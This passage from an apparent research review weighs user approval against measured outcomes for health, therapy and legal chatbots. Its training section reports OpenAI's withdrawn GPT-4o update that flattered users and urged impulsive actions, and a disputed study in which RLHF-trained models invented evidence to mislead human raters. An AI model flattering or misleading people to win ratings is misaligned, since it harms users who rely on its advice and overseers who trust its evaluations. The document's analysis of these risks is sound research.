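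The safety results also need careful reading because they depend on a filter, which checked every message and replaced those it flagged as harmful before participants could read them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 people would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. The researchers trained the filter on examples graded by professionals, who often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.11 and 0.35, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers dropped the least consistent graders and the disputed examples. A filter trained this way should catch blatantly bad advice but could easily miss advice that professionals would disagree about.

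The researchers have since enlarged the study, which is still a preprint. ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a Japanese summary of the August 2026 version, gives a sample of 6,474 people, who talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B or the much newer Gemini 3 Pro. Between 75% and 79% of those who discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the hobby group. None of the three models produced a lasting gain in well-being over the hobby chat, so GPT-4o's age matters less than one might expect.

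### Surveys on following and checking advice

Fewer people report following a chatbot's advice when they choose when to consult it. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people on Prolific, of whom 63 had used a chatbot for health information. Among those users, 48.4% said they had followed the advice and 19.4% had cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums and social media.

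The reported percentages match 30 and 12 people out of 62, not 63, so one person probably skipped the questions. With so few respondents, the true share who followed the advice could be from about 36% to 61%, and the share who checked it from 11% to 31%. Differences between sources are also uncertain for this reason.

People have little reason to check advice they are going to ignore, so the low rate of checking matters mainly among those who followed the advice. Between 18 and 30 of the 62 people (29% to 48%) followed it without checking, depending on how many of the 12 checkers were also followers.

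The 48.4% here and the 75.6% in the trial come from different kinds of conversation, so the gap between them doesn't show that people have become more or less trusting. Many questions that people ask at home, such as what a blood test measures, produce no advice to follow. In the trial, everyone had a long conversation about a problem, and more than half of them had it with a chatbot instructed to emphasise safety, to be concrete or both.

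Uswitch, a British price-comparison company that benefits from a striking headline, asked people directly whether AI advice had harmed them. Its *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) reports that 43% of UK adults had asked a chatbot for advice on something personal, and that 18%, or about four in ten of those who had asked, had acted on such advice without a second opinion. Among AI users, 23% said that incorrect advice had caused them a real problem, including embarrassment (30%), financial losses (25%) and health scares (24%). If these last three figures are shares of the 23%, as seems likely, about 6% of AI users blame a chatbot for losing them money.

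Self-reports like these can undercount or overcount harm. Some people never learn that the advice was bad, while others blame the chatbot for a loss caused by bad luck or for a decision they had already made. The survey is decent evidence that many people believe they have been harmed, but it can't establish how many actually were.

### Patients with real appointments

Medical records are a better check than patients' memory because someone else writes them. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) used them to follow patients at a Boston clinic for eight weeks after an appointment. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google chatbot built to interview patients. AMIE then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. One hundred patients finished the conversation,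 and the analysis covers the 98 who also saw the doctor.

Because every patient used AMIE, the study can't show whether anyone fared better than they would have with an ordinary appointment.

Patients reported high satisfaction, and their attitudes to AI improved. However, they filled in the satisfaction survey after a debriefing with a physician, who had watched the whole chat and whose job was to answer questions and correct errors. Some of their goodwill may therefore be due to the physician rather than the AI.

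The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety, but they stepped in with a remark three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care and once to correct a date. Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. The result is reassuring for a supervised chatbot with patients at fairly low risk, but it is little evidence of how safe a chatbot is for someone at home with a symptom such as a thunderclap headache.

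After eight weeks, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. It was AMIE's top suggestion in 56% of cases, among its top three in 75% and in its full list of up to seven in 90%. This comparison isn't fully independent, because the clinic's doctors received AMIE's list before the appointment. If a doctor accepted a suggestion and wrote it in the notes, the suggestion would then match the records used to judge it. Tests such as scans or blood work confirmed only 46 of the 98 diagnoses, and AMIE tended to do slightly better on the other 52. That could be because those cases were easier, or because no test result had contradicted the suggestion.

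Independent evaluators compared treatment plans from AMIE and from doctors without knowing the source. They rated AMIE's plans about as appropriate and safe as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective. Neither patients nor doctors saw AMIE's plans, so nobody acted on them. The study is rare in having both approval ratings and a later accuracy check for the same people, but it has no evidence that the chatbot changed what happened to them.

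### Visits to the doctor after asking an AI

A chatbot might also affect people's health by changing how they deal with doctors. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 people in China and surveyed 546 others who had used AI to interpret symptoms. Interviewees said AI helped them judge how serious a problem was, prepare questions and understand what the doctor told them. Survey respondents who rated the AI's explanations more highly also reported taking a more active part in consultations, and their ratings were indirectly linked to greater trust in doctors.

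The indirect link between rating the AI highly and trusting physicians is the sum of two paths. People who rated the AI one point higher out of five scored 0.69 points higher on "diagnosis validation", and each point of that went with 0.15 points more trust in physicians, so this path contributes 0.69 × 0.15, or about 0.10 points. A similar path through understanding the diagnosis adds 0.65 × 0.20, or 0.13. The total of 0.23 points is modest, and it may not be an effect of AI at all, because everyone answered all the questions in one sitting and people who give one high rating tend to give others.

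There was no control group here either. To qualify, respondents had to have seen a doctor or other health professional in the previous six months, though not necessarily about the problem they had taken to the AI. The survey therefore excluded anyone whom a chatbot had persuaded to avoid doctors altogether, the people most at risk from under-triage. One measure, "calibrated illness appraisal", recorded whether people felt that AI had helped them judge their symptoms sensibly. Nobody compared their judgements with a diagnosis, so despite its name the measure does not show how accurate those judgements were.

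Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, had 25 patients keep diaries for four weeks about how they used language models during their care, then interviewed them. All 25 used the models, so the study had no comparison group. The patients used the models to weigh decisions, prepare for appointments, understand medical terms and get emotional support, and the mix of uses changed as treatment went on.

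The diaries cover 25 people, too few to show whether any of this improved anyone's health, but they illustrate why it is hard to connect a single rating to a single outcome. A patient might consult a chatbot before an appointment, after it, and again when the pills cause a rash, as well as getting advice from the doctor. If the patient recovers, it is very hard to tell which advice helped.

### Individual cases of harm and benefit

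Kopka and colleagues mention a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromism, or bromide poisoning, after following advice on how to eat less salt. The link to the advice is more convincing than in most such stories because bromism is rare today and people seldom swallow bromide by accident. By contrast, someone who stays at home on a chatbot's advice and has a stroke might have stayed at home anyway.

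Like the invented court citations, the case shows that a harm happens but not how often. Going by KFF's March poll, roughly 85 million American adults ask a chatbot about health in a year. With one published poisoning among so many users, the danger could affect a handful of people a year, or it could be much more common and doctors miss it because they don't ask patients where they got the idea. Journals also prefer unusual cases, so a doctor is far more likely to write up a bromide poisoning than a patient who waited two days too long with asthma, although such delays may well be more common.

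Success stories are also limited evidence. Nan Zhong's partial success in one of his AI-assisted lawsuits against universities shows that a person without a lawyer can get past an early obstacle in court with AI's help, but not that this is likely.

The benefits of medical advice are often harder to prove than harms such as poisoning. If a chatbot sends someone with a sudden headache to hospital and a scan finds a bleed, the advice was correct. It may have saved the patient's life, but only if they would otherwise have stayed at home, and a search engine or a worried spouse might have sent them just as quickly. Conversely, many real benefits are never recorded. If a chatbot correctly tells a parent at 3 a.m. that a child's mild fever can wait until morning, no doctor hears about the hospital trip they avoided.

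## Mental-health chatbots: user satisfaction and measured symptoms

In trials of therapy chatbots, participants answer questionnaires about their symptoms before and after using the chatbot, and many also say how satisfied they are or how well they get on with it. Because both measures often come from the same people, approval can be compared with results more directly than for most advice tools.

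The usual questionnaire for depression is the PHQ-9. People rate how often nine problems, such as poor sleep and low mood, have bothered them in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The total runs from 0 to 27, and higher scores mean worse symptoms. The GAD-7 measures anxiety the same way with seven questions, for a total of 0 to 21. In many trials, researchers gauge users' approval by measuring the working alliance, a psychotherapy term for the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and methods. They take a scale written for human therapy, replace "therapist" with the chatbot's name, and average the answers to get a score from 1 to 5.

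Symptom scores are not fully independent of user satisfaction. Participants know whether they got the chatbot, and a grateful user may rate the same two weeks slightly more positively. Choosing the next lower answer on three of the PHQ-9's nine questions reduces the score by 3 points, nearly the whole effect in the best-known trial.

### How a 2-point benefit feels like a 6-point recovery

In a hypothetical trial, everyone starts with a PHQ-9 depression score of 16. After eight weeks, the chatbot group averages 10 and the control group averages 12. The chatbot users improve by 6 points, but only 2 of those points are due to the chatbot, because the control group improved by 4 without it. The users feel the whole improvement and can't tell how much of it would have happened anyway. If the chatbot had no effect, they would still feel a 4-point improvement and might reasonably recommend it.

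*Effectiveness of artificial intelligence chatbots on mental health & well-being* describes a trial in which students' PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 5.25 points with a chatbot and by 2.98 points without one.

Part of the fall in a control group is natural recovery. Episodes of depression often lift without treatment, and the exams or the break-up that set off the anxiety recede into the past. Another part comes from the timing of the first questionnaire. People tend to seek help in an unusually bad fortnight, and the next fortnight they describe is likely to be closer to their normal state. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and a simple formula gives its expected size:

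expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

Here r is the correlation between two scores from the same people without treatment. If the average is 6 and r is 0.8, people who first score 15 will average 6 + 0.8 × 9 = 13.2 the next time, a fall of 1.8 points without treatment. The effect is larger when a trial admits only people with high scores.

Dropout can inflate both satisfaction and measured improvement. Suppose 60 of 100 users like a chatbot and improve by 8 points, while the other 40 dislike it and improve by 3. The average improvement is 6 points, and satisfaction is 60%. If 30 of the dissatisfied users leave before the final survey, the average among those who remain is 7.3 points, and satisfaction is 86%. Uneven dropout can also distort a comparison between groups. *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, a trial in Hong Kong, assigned 62 people to each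 group. Everyone in the chatbot group completed both sets of questionnaires, but only 41 people in the nurse group did, so the other 21 people's opinions of the nurses are unknown.

A control group accounts for natural recovery and regression to the mean, but the result also depends on what that group receives. People on a waiting list receive nothing until the trial ends. They may feel disappointed, or they may delay seeking other help because they expect to get the chatbot soon, and either could make the chatbot look more effective than it is. An active control gives people something else, such as a self-help book, group therapy or another chatbot. This also accounts for the benefits of getting attention and feeling that one is doing something. The hobby chats provided these benefits in the British trial of personal advice.

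### Therabot: half the fall also happened on the waiting list

The best-known trial, published by Heinz and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2025, tested Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that the researchers recruited 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

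Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that symptoms fell by 51% among users with depression, who found the chatbot helpful and felt better after talking to it. Their working alliance with the chatbot was similar to that of outpatient psychotherapy patients in other research, but nobody in this trial had a human therapist for a direct comparison.

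The 51% is a before-and-after figure. After four weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22, so people without the chatbot improved more than half as much as users did. If the 51% corresponds to the 7.93-point fall, Therabot itself reduced scores by about 24%.

That still leaves a difference of 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight, which is a large effect for an app. The results for anxiety were also good, with a difference of 0.84 standard deviations at four weeks and 0.79 at eight. But the follow-up was short, and participants could keep using Therabot during it, so the trial can't show whether the benefit lasts after people stop using it. Staff also supervised participants unusually closely. They read the chatbot's messages after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns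 and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

### Chatbots against therapists and usual care

Woebot is an older chatbot that teaches exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), the first trial, randomly assigned 70 students to two weeks of Woebot or to written information. According to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, depression improved by about 0.44 standard deviations more with Woebot, and anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

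A later trial, *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment* (Gleason, Flom and colleagues, 2025), assigned 141 patients aged 13 to 17 at an American children's hospital to either four weeks of Woebot or four online CBT group sessions led by a clinician. The teenagers rated their alliance with Woebot at 3.73 and with the clinician at 3.63. They found the two treatments about equally acceptable, with medians of 28.0 for Woebot and 29.1 for the group out of 36.

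Depression scores on the PHQ-9, with one question removed, fell by 1.9 points with Woebot and 1.7 with the group. At the end of treatment, the estimated difference was 0.67 points in Woebot's favour (95% interval from 2.30 points better to 0.96 worse). The interval ruled out Woebot being 2 points worse, which was the researchers' preset criterion for calling it "noninferior".

This trial had no untreated group. The falls of 1.7 to 1.9 points are about what regression to the mean produced in the invented example, so both treatments may have worked, or neither may have done much. The final depression score was also missing or incomplete for 28% of participants, and several researchers worked for Woebot's maker.

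*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2026) compared Wysa, another chatbot that draws on a library of prepared content, with usual care for patients in London who were waiting for NHS talking therapy. In interviews, patients described the app as easy to use and potentially helpful, and one called it "credible because it helps". But over 12 weeks, PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Patients in both groups had also had about six NHS therapy sessions by then, so Wysa users could easily credit the app for improvement that may have come from therapy.

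The trial was far too small to show that Wysa doesn't work. The researchers planned to enrol 480 patients but could analyse only 46. The interval for the difference includes a benefit of 2.8 points. They interviewed just four people.

### A larger trial, and one that used ordinary ChatGPT

The trial of Kai, a chatbot that works through messaging apps, is much larger and followed people for longer. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of Kai, weekly group therapy with psychologists, or a waiting list (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*). *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that students rated Kai and the human therapists as equally warm and professional. The lead researcher is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai.

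*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) appears to be a second analysis of the same trial. It reports that GAD-7 scores fell from 7.22 to 6.31 with Kai and rose from 7.50 to 8.66 on the waiting list. Kai users improved by about 0.9 points on average, but the benefit relative to the control group was 2.1 points. The students took part during a period of national stress, and the chatbot seems to have protected them from getting worse. Because users couldn't notice the worsening they avoided, their own impressions would have understated the benefit in this trial.

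Kai also did better than group therapy on anxiety, but group therapy did no better than the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress didn't differ between the groups. Three months after the programme ended, Kai users were still 2.0 points better than the waiting list on anxiety and 1.8 on depression, although only 64% of students answered that survey.

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their mood use a general-purpose one rather than one built for therapy. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared the therapy chatbot ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT and with no chatbot, in 147 adults over three weeks. Compared with the control group, depression scores on the PHQ-9 improved by 2.67 points more with ChatMind and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure,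 but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire. Roughly 40% to 50% of participants dropped out, depending on which of the paper's figures is right. The researchers didn't measure satisfaction. A larger share of participants finished all their sessions with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%), which could mean that they preferred ChatGPT, but ChatMind was also harder to access.

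The table compares changes in depression by the end of treatment in these trials. The changes for ChatMind and ChatGPT come from the researchers' statistical model.

| Chatbot | Compared with | Users' opinion | Change with chatbot | Change in comparison group | Difference | Last symptom survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | Alliance like outpatient therapy | −6.13 | −2.63 | −3.50 | 8 weeks |
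| Kai | Waiting list | As warm as human therapists | −0.92 | +0.99 | −1.91 | About 6 months |
| Kai | Group therapy | As warm as human therapists | −0.92 | −0.27 | −0.65 | About 6 months |
| Woebot | Online group CBT | Alliance 3.73 (group 3.63) | −1.90 | −1.74 | −0.16 | 4 weeks |
| Wysa | Usual NHS care | Potentially helpful | −2.62 | −2.59 | −0.03 | 12 weeks |
| ChatMind | No chatbot | Not measured | −2.03 | +0.64 | −2.67 | 3 weeks |
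| ChatGPT | No chatbot | Not measured | −1.83 | +0.64 | −2.47 | 3 weeks |

Wysa's users improved almost three times as much as Kai's, but only Kai's users did clearly better than a control group. Ranking the two chatbots by how much better their users felt would therefore put them in the wrong order, at least on these figures.

### What the pooled results add

Meta-analyses generally find that chatbots reduce depression somewhat, but their estimates of the effect vary. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, includes a meta-analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 people that found reductions of 0.26 standard deviations in depression and 0.19 in anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports an effect of 0.40 on depression and almost exactly zero on anxiety. In adolescents and young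 adults, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* finds an effect of 0.35 on mental distress overall. It also finds signs that some unfavourable trials went unpublished, though a statistical correction for this barely changed the result.

There is only weak evidence that chatbots look less effective against an active control than against a waiting list, although one would expect them to. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* reports an effect on depression of 0.60 against active controls and 0.49 against passive ones, and the difference wasn't significant. The trials in the two categories differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that a waiting list is a fair comparison. An active control also isn't necessarily much like seeing a therapist. In the 18-trial meta-analysis, the controls included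 books, an internet source and a daily rating of one's emotions.

If scores vary as much as they did in the ChatMind trial, effects of 0.26 to 0.60 correspond to about 1.5 to 3.4 points on the PHQ-9. Kuta and colleagues cite 3.3 points as the smallest change that matters to a patient, while Heinz and colleagues use 5. An average benefit below these thresholds can still be worthwhile, because it may come from a few people who improve a lot.

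Results also vary widely around these averages. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pools 11 trials and finds an average benefit of 0.46 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that runs from a large benefit to a slight harm. The reported P-value of .01 is hard to reconcile with that interval. The paper estimates that the true effect in a new, similar trial could be anywhere from a benefit of 1.50 standard deviations to a harm of 0.58. A favourable average is therefore weak evidence that a particular chatbot works.

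Much less is known about whether the benefits last. Only two of the 18 trials followed people for three months, and pooled estimates of long-term effects are hard to find. The Kai follow-up is therefore valuable despite its missing participants.

### Do the people who like the chatbot most improve most?

Trials that record both alliance and symptoms often report a separate average for each, which doesn't show whether the same people had good scores on both. The Kai trial is an exception. Students who felt a stronger alliance used the chatbot more (β = 0.31) and improved more. An alliance one standard deviation stronger went with symptoms about 0.58 standard deviations lower (β = −0.58), after allowing for the other variables in the model.

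This association is strong, but the researchers randomised access to the chatbot, not how people felt about it. Students who were recovering for other reasons may have credited Kai and rated it highly. Both measures were also self-reported, so a tendency to answer positively could make them correlate, as in Ding and Wang's survey.

Measuring alliance early helps with the first problem. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults who used Ash, a chatbot trained for mental health. Stronger early alliance and greater use were associated with better results later. Depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations on average, a very large change, though the researchers classified 57.2% of participants as non-responding. The study had no control group, and some of the researchers worked for the developer. It also admitted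 only people with at least moderate symptoms, whose scores would probably have fallen anyway.

There are good reasons to think alliance is part of the treatment. Research on human psychotherapy has long linked a stronger alliance to better results, and someone who trusts a chatbot may tell it more and be more willing to try a difficult exercise. Warmth made models less accurate on factual questions, but in therapy, feeling understood may itself help.

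Other evidence also suggests that users can like a chatbot but benefit little from it. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) found an average alliance score of 3.64 among 1,205 users within five days of installing the app, nearly the same as the 3.63 the teenagers gave their human clinician. Yet in the London trial, Wysa's users improved no more than the control group. The two studies involved different app versions and different patients, so this isn't a direct test, but it shows that an alliance score as high as a human clinician's doesn't guarantee a measurable benefit.

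Researchers would have to vary the relationship itself to separate the two explanations. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, giving 60 Afghan women plain GPT-4, GPT-4 with instructions to listen empathetically, or a place on a waiting list. The empathetic version had a more positive tone and matched the women's language more closely, and closer matching was associated with larger falls in anxiety and depression. But with about 20 women per group, the margin of error on any comparison is around 0.6 standard deviations, so the trial could miss small or moderate effects.

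### Heavy use and poor well-being

Critics worry that heavy chatbot use deepens isolation. A survey could easily find that the heaviest users are the worst off without establishing that chatbots were the cause, because lonelier people may use them more to begin with. In the Kai trial, researchers measured students' loneliness before anyone got access, and the very lonely students went on to use the chatbot about twice as much as the least lonely ones.

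Suppose lonely students start with a well-being score of 40 out of 100 and gain 8 points from using a chatbot, while other students start at 60, use it half as much and gain 4. The heavy users end at 48 and the light users at 64. In a survey taken then, the heavy users would score 16 points lower, even though the chatbot had helped them more.

Lonelier students in the Kai trial improved more, and the analysis attributes their extra improvement in anxiety to greater use. This doesn't prove that more use is better, since people who feel helped have a reason to keep using a chatbot. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a later study of Ash, notes that people may stop using a chatbot because they feel particularly bad or because they feel well enough not to need it. In that study, all four measures of use predicted a stronger alliance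 with the chatbot, but improvements in daily functioning were associated mainly with regular use. A developer who judged the product by how attached users felt could therefore encourage kinds of use that do little for users' daily functioning.

Assigning people to different amounts of use gives better evidence. In one trial of 74 people, described in the review of student trials, daily check-ins from a chatbot reduced symptoms more than less frequent check-ins did. The trial lasted a few weeks and had about 25 people per group, so it is not evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day over many months.

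Liking a chatbot may also affect whether people seek therapy. Dolan reports that Kai's users became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. That may be sensible for a student whose mild anxiety has eased. But Kai did not measurably help with post-traumatic stress, and a student with those symptoms could be worse off if they delayed seeing a therapist because the chatbot was easy to talk to.

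## Training assistants on lay preferences or on expert rubrics

Developers use ratings to train chatbots as well as to judge them. This training makes chatbots give more of the kinds of answers that people rated highly, whether people liked those answers for their accuracy or their flattery.

### From pairs of answers to a reward signal

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with preference data. People read two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, or users press thumbs up or thumbs down.

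The developer then fits a reward model to these choices. This second model reads a question and an answer and outputs a score, and the developer adjusts it until its scores predict people's choices as well as possible. The usual formula is the logistic one behind Chatbot Arena's rankings, with z as the difference between the two answers' scores, but here nobody lists the features that count. If raters tend to pick longer or warmer answers, the reward model will score such answers higher, even if nobody decided that it should.

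In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to many questions and the reward model scores them. Software then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, which limits how much the training can change it to raise its scores.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose a chatbot gives reassuring and plain answers equally often, and raters choose the reassuring answer in 55% of comparisons. The reward model will score the reassuring answer ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, higher. If training reaches the best balance between the score and the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, it multiplies the odds of a reassuring answer by e^(0.20/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

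| Strength of penalty (β) | Share of reassuring answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

A split of 55 to 45 would look harmless in a survey, but with a weak penalty the chatbot ends up reassuring almost everyone.

The same arithmetic applies to good qualities, so if raters choose the accurate answer 55% of the time, training will favour accuracy just as strongly. But a chatbot can become more reassuring without learning any medicine, so reassurance may be the easier way to raise its score. More training can also make the result worse. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues in which training against a learned reward model eventually lowered the score from a "gold" model that stood in for the real goal.

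### An early experiment and a dispute over its code

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback produces models that fool people. They distinguished between what the developer wants (correct answers), what people approve of when short of time, and the automatic score the model is trained to raise.

In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. The researchers compared people's approval before and after training with three reward signals.

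| Task and reward signal | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passage questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model was barely more correct, but it invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

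Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code behind these results and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the evidence. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they no longer found support for the original claims. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but the percentages in the table are no longer a good guide to how large the effect is.

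### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Better evidence of the general problem comes from ChatGPT, which millions of people were using. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

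The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

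This doesn't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs data, because the update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time.

Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that has learned to win approval should do well in them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add such tests and treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

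### How HealthBench adds up points

An alternative is to have experts write down what a good answer should contain. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, does this for health. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe it as 5,000 conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the negative ones penalise things an answer shouldn't do. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the formula for each conversation:

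score = points for all criteria the answer meets / total points for the positive criteria

A conversation can therefore get a negative score. The overall result is the average across all conversations, with a negative average counted as 0.

HealthBench uses a language model to grade answers. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied its method to Google's AI summaries, with a separate GPT-4.1 request for every criterion.

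In an invented example, a user tells two chatbots that a terrible headache came on within seconds. Both ask about a stiff neck, but one kindly says the headache is probably tension, while the other bluntly tells the user to go to hospital.

| Criterion | Points | Pleasant answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to go to an emergency department now | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Acknowledges the user's fear and explains the advice in everyday words | +5 | +5 | 0 |
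| Asks about other warning signs, such as a stiff neck | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Says the headache is probably harmless | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Total out of 18 | | 0 | 13 |

The plain answer scores 72% and the pleasant one scores zero, although a frightened lay user might well prefer it. The pleasant answer would have scored 8 out of 18, or 44%, if the rubric's author had not thought to include the last criterion.

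Adding up points can also hide a serious error. An answer that kindly called the headache harmless but recommended hospital to be safe would meet all four criteria and get 10 out of 18, even though some readers would stay at home. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which any safety-critical error reduces an answer's score to zero.

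### Training on the criteria

A developer can use the rubric score as the reward in training, instead of a score from a reward model fitted to people's choices. Gunjal and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. In one experiment, they trained versions of the model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

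| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A language model's overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same rating, made by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |

Giving the rater a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into criteria added another 4.2. Criteria written by a language model worked about as well as those written by physicians, provided the model had a good answer to work from. This matters because physicians' time is expensive.

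The experiment doesn't show that rubrics are better than lay preferences, because Gunjal and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on people's choices. The two rating methods in the table used ratings from a language model. The test also favoured the rubric methods, since HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics. A multiple-choice science exam was a more independent check, and on it a model trained with science rubrics did up to 7% better, in relative terms, than one trained on overall ratings.

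Negative criteria, like the one that caught the false reassurance, made no difference to scores in these experiments, which were 37.2% with or without them. The researchers suggest that language models are bad at writing such criteria because they have to anticipate another model's mistakes. This is a worrying gap for safety and a good reason to have clinicians write at least the negative criteria.

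*Health-SCORE* (2026), a later method, uses a shared list of 29 criteria. It raised GPT-5's score for taking context into account on one group of HealthBench tasks from 0.23 to 0.50, but its accuracy score only from 0.64 to 0.69. A second grading model gave almost identical results. This comparison appears to have applied the criteria while GPT-5 was answering rather than during training, so it is better evidence that the criteria are useful than that training on them works.

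### Rubrics for law and finance

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to law and finance. For it, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions, based on their own work or their clients' enquiries, and 19,356 criteria for grading answers. The legal criteria include procedural correctness and how well an answer applies the law to the user's facts. The researchers also encouraged the professionals to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, which avoids some of the ambiguity in questions about "UK law".

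In November 2025, the best models scored 0.51 on finance and 0.50 on law. On the hardest questions, they scored 0.39 on finance and 0.37 on law. They often reached correct conclusions through incomplete or unclear reasoning, and sometimes made inaccurate legal or financial judgements. Newer models may well score higher.

About 47% of the legal questions and 26% of the finance questions in *PRBench* represent non-expert users, but professionals wrote those too. A lawyer imagining a tenant's question will probably include details a real tenant might omit, such as the date on a letter. *PRBench* also tests answers rather than training methods, so it provides no evidence that training on criteria like its own improves legal or financial advice.

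### Disagreement between doctors

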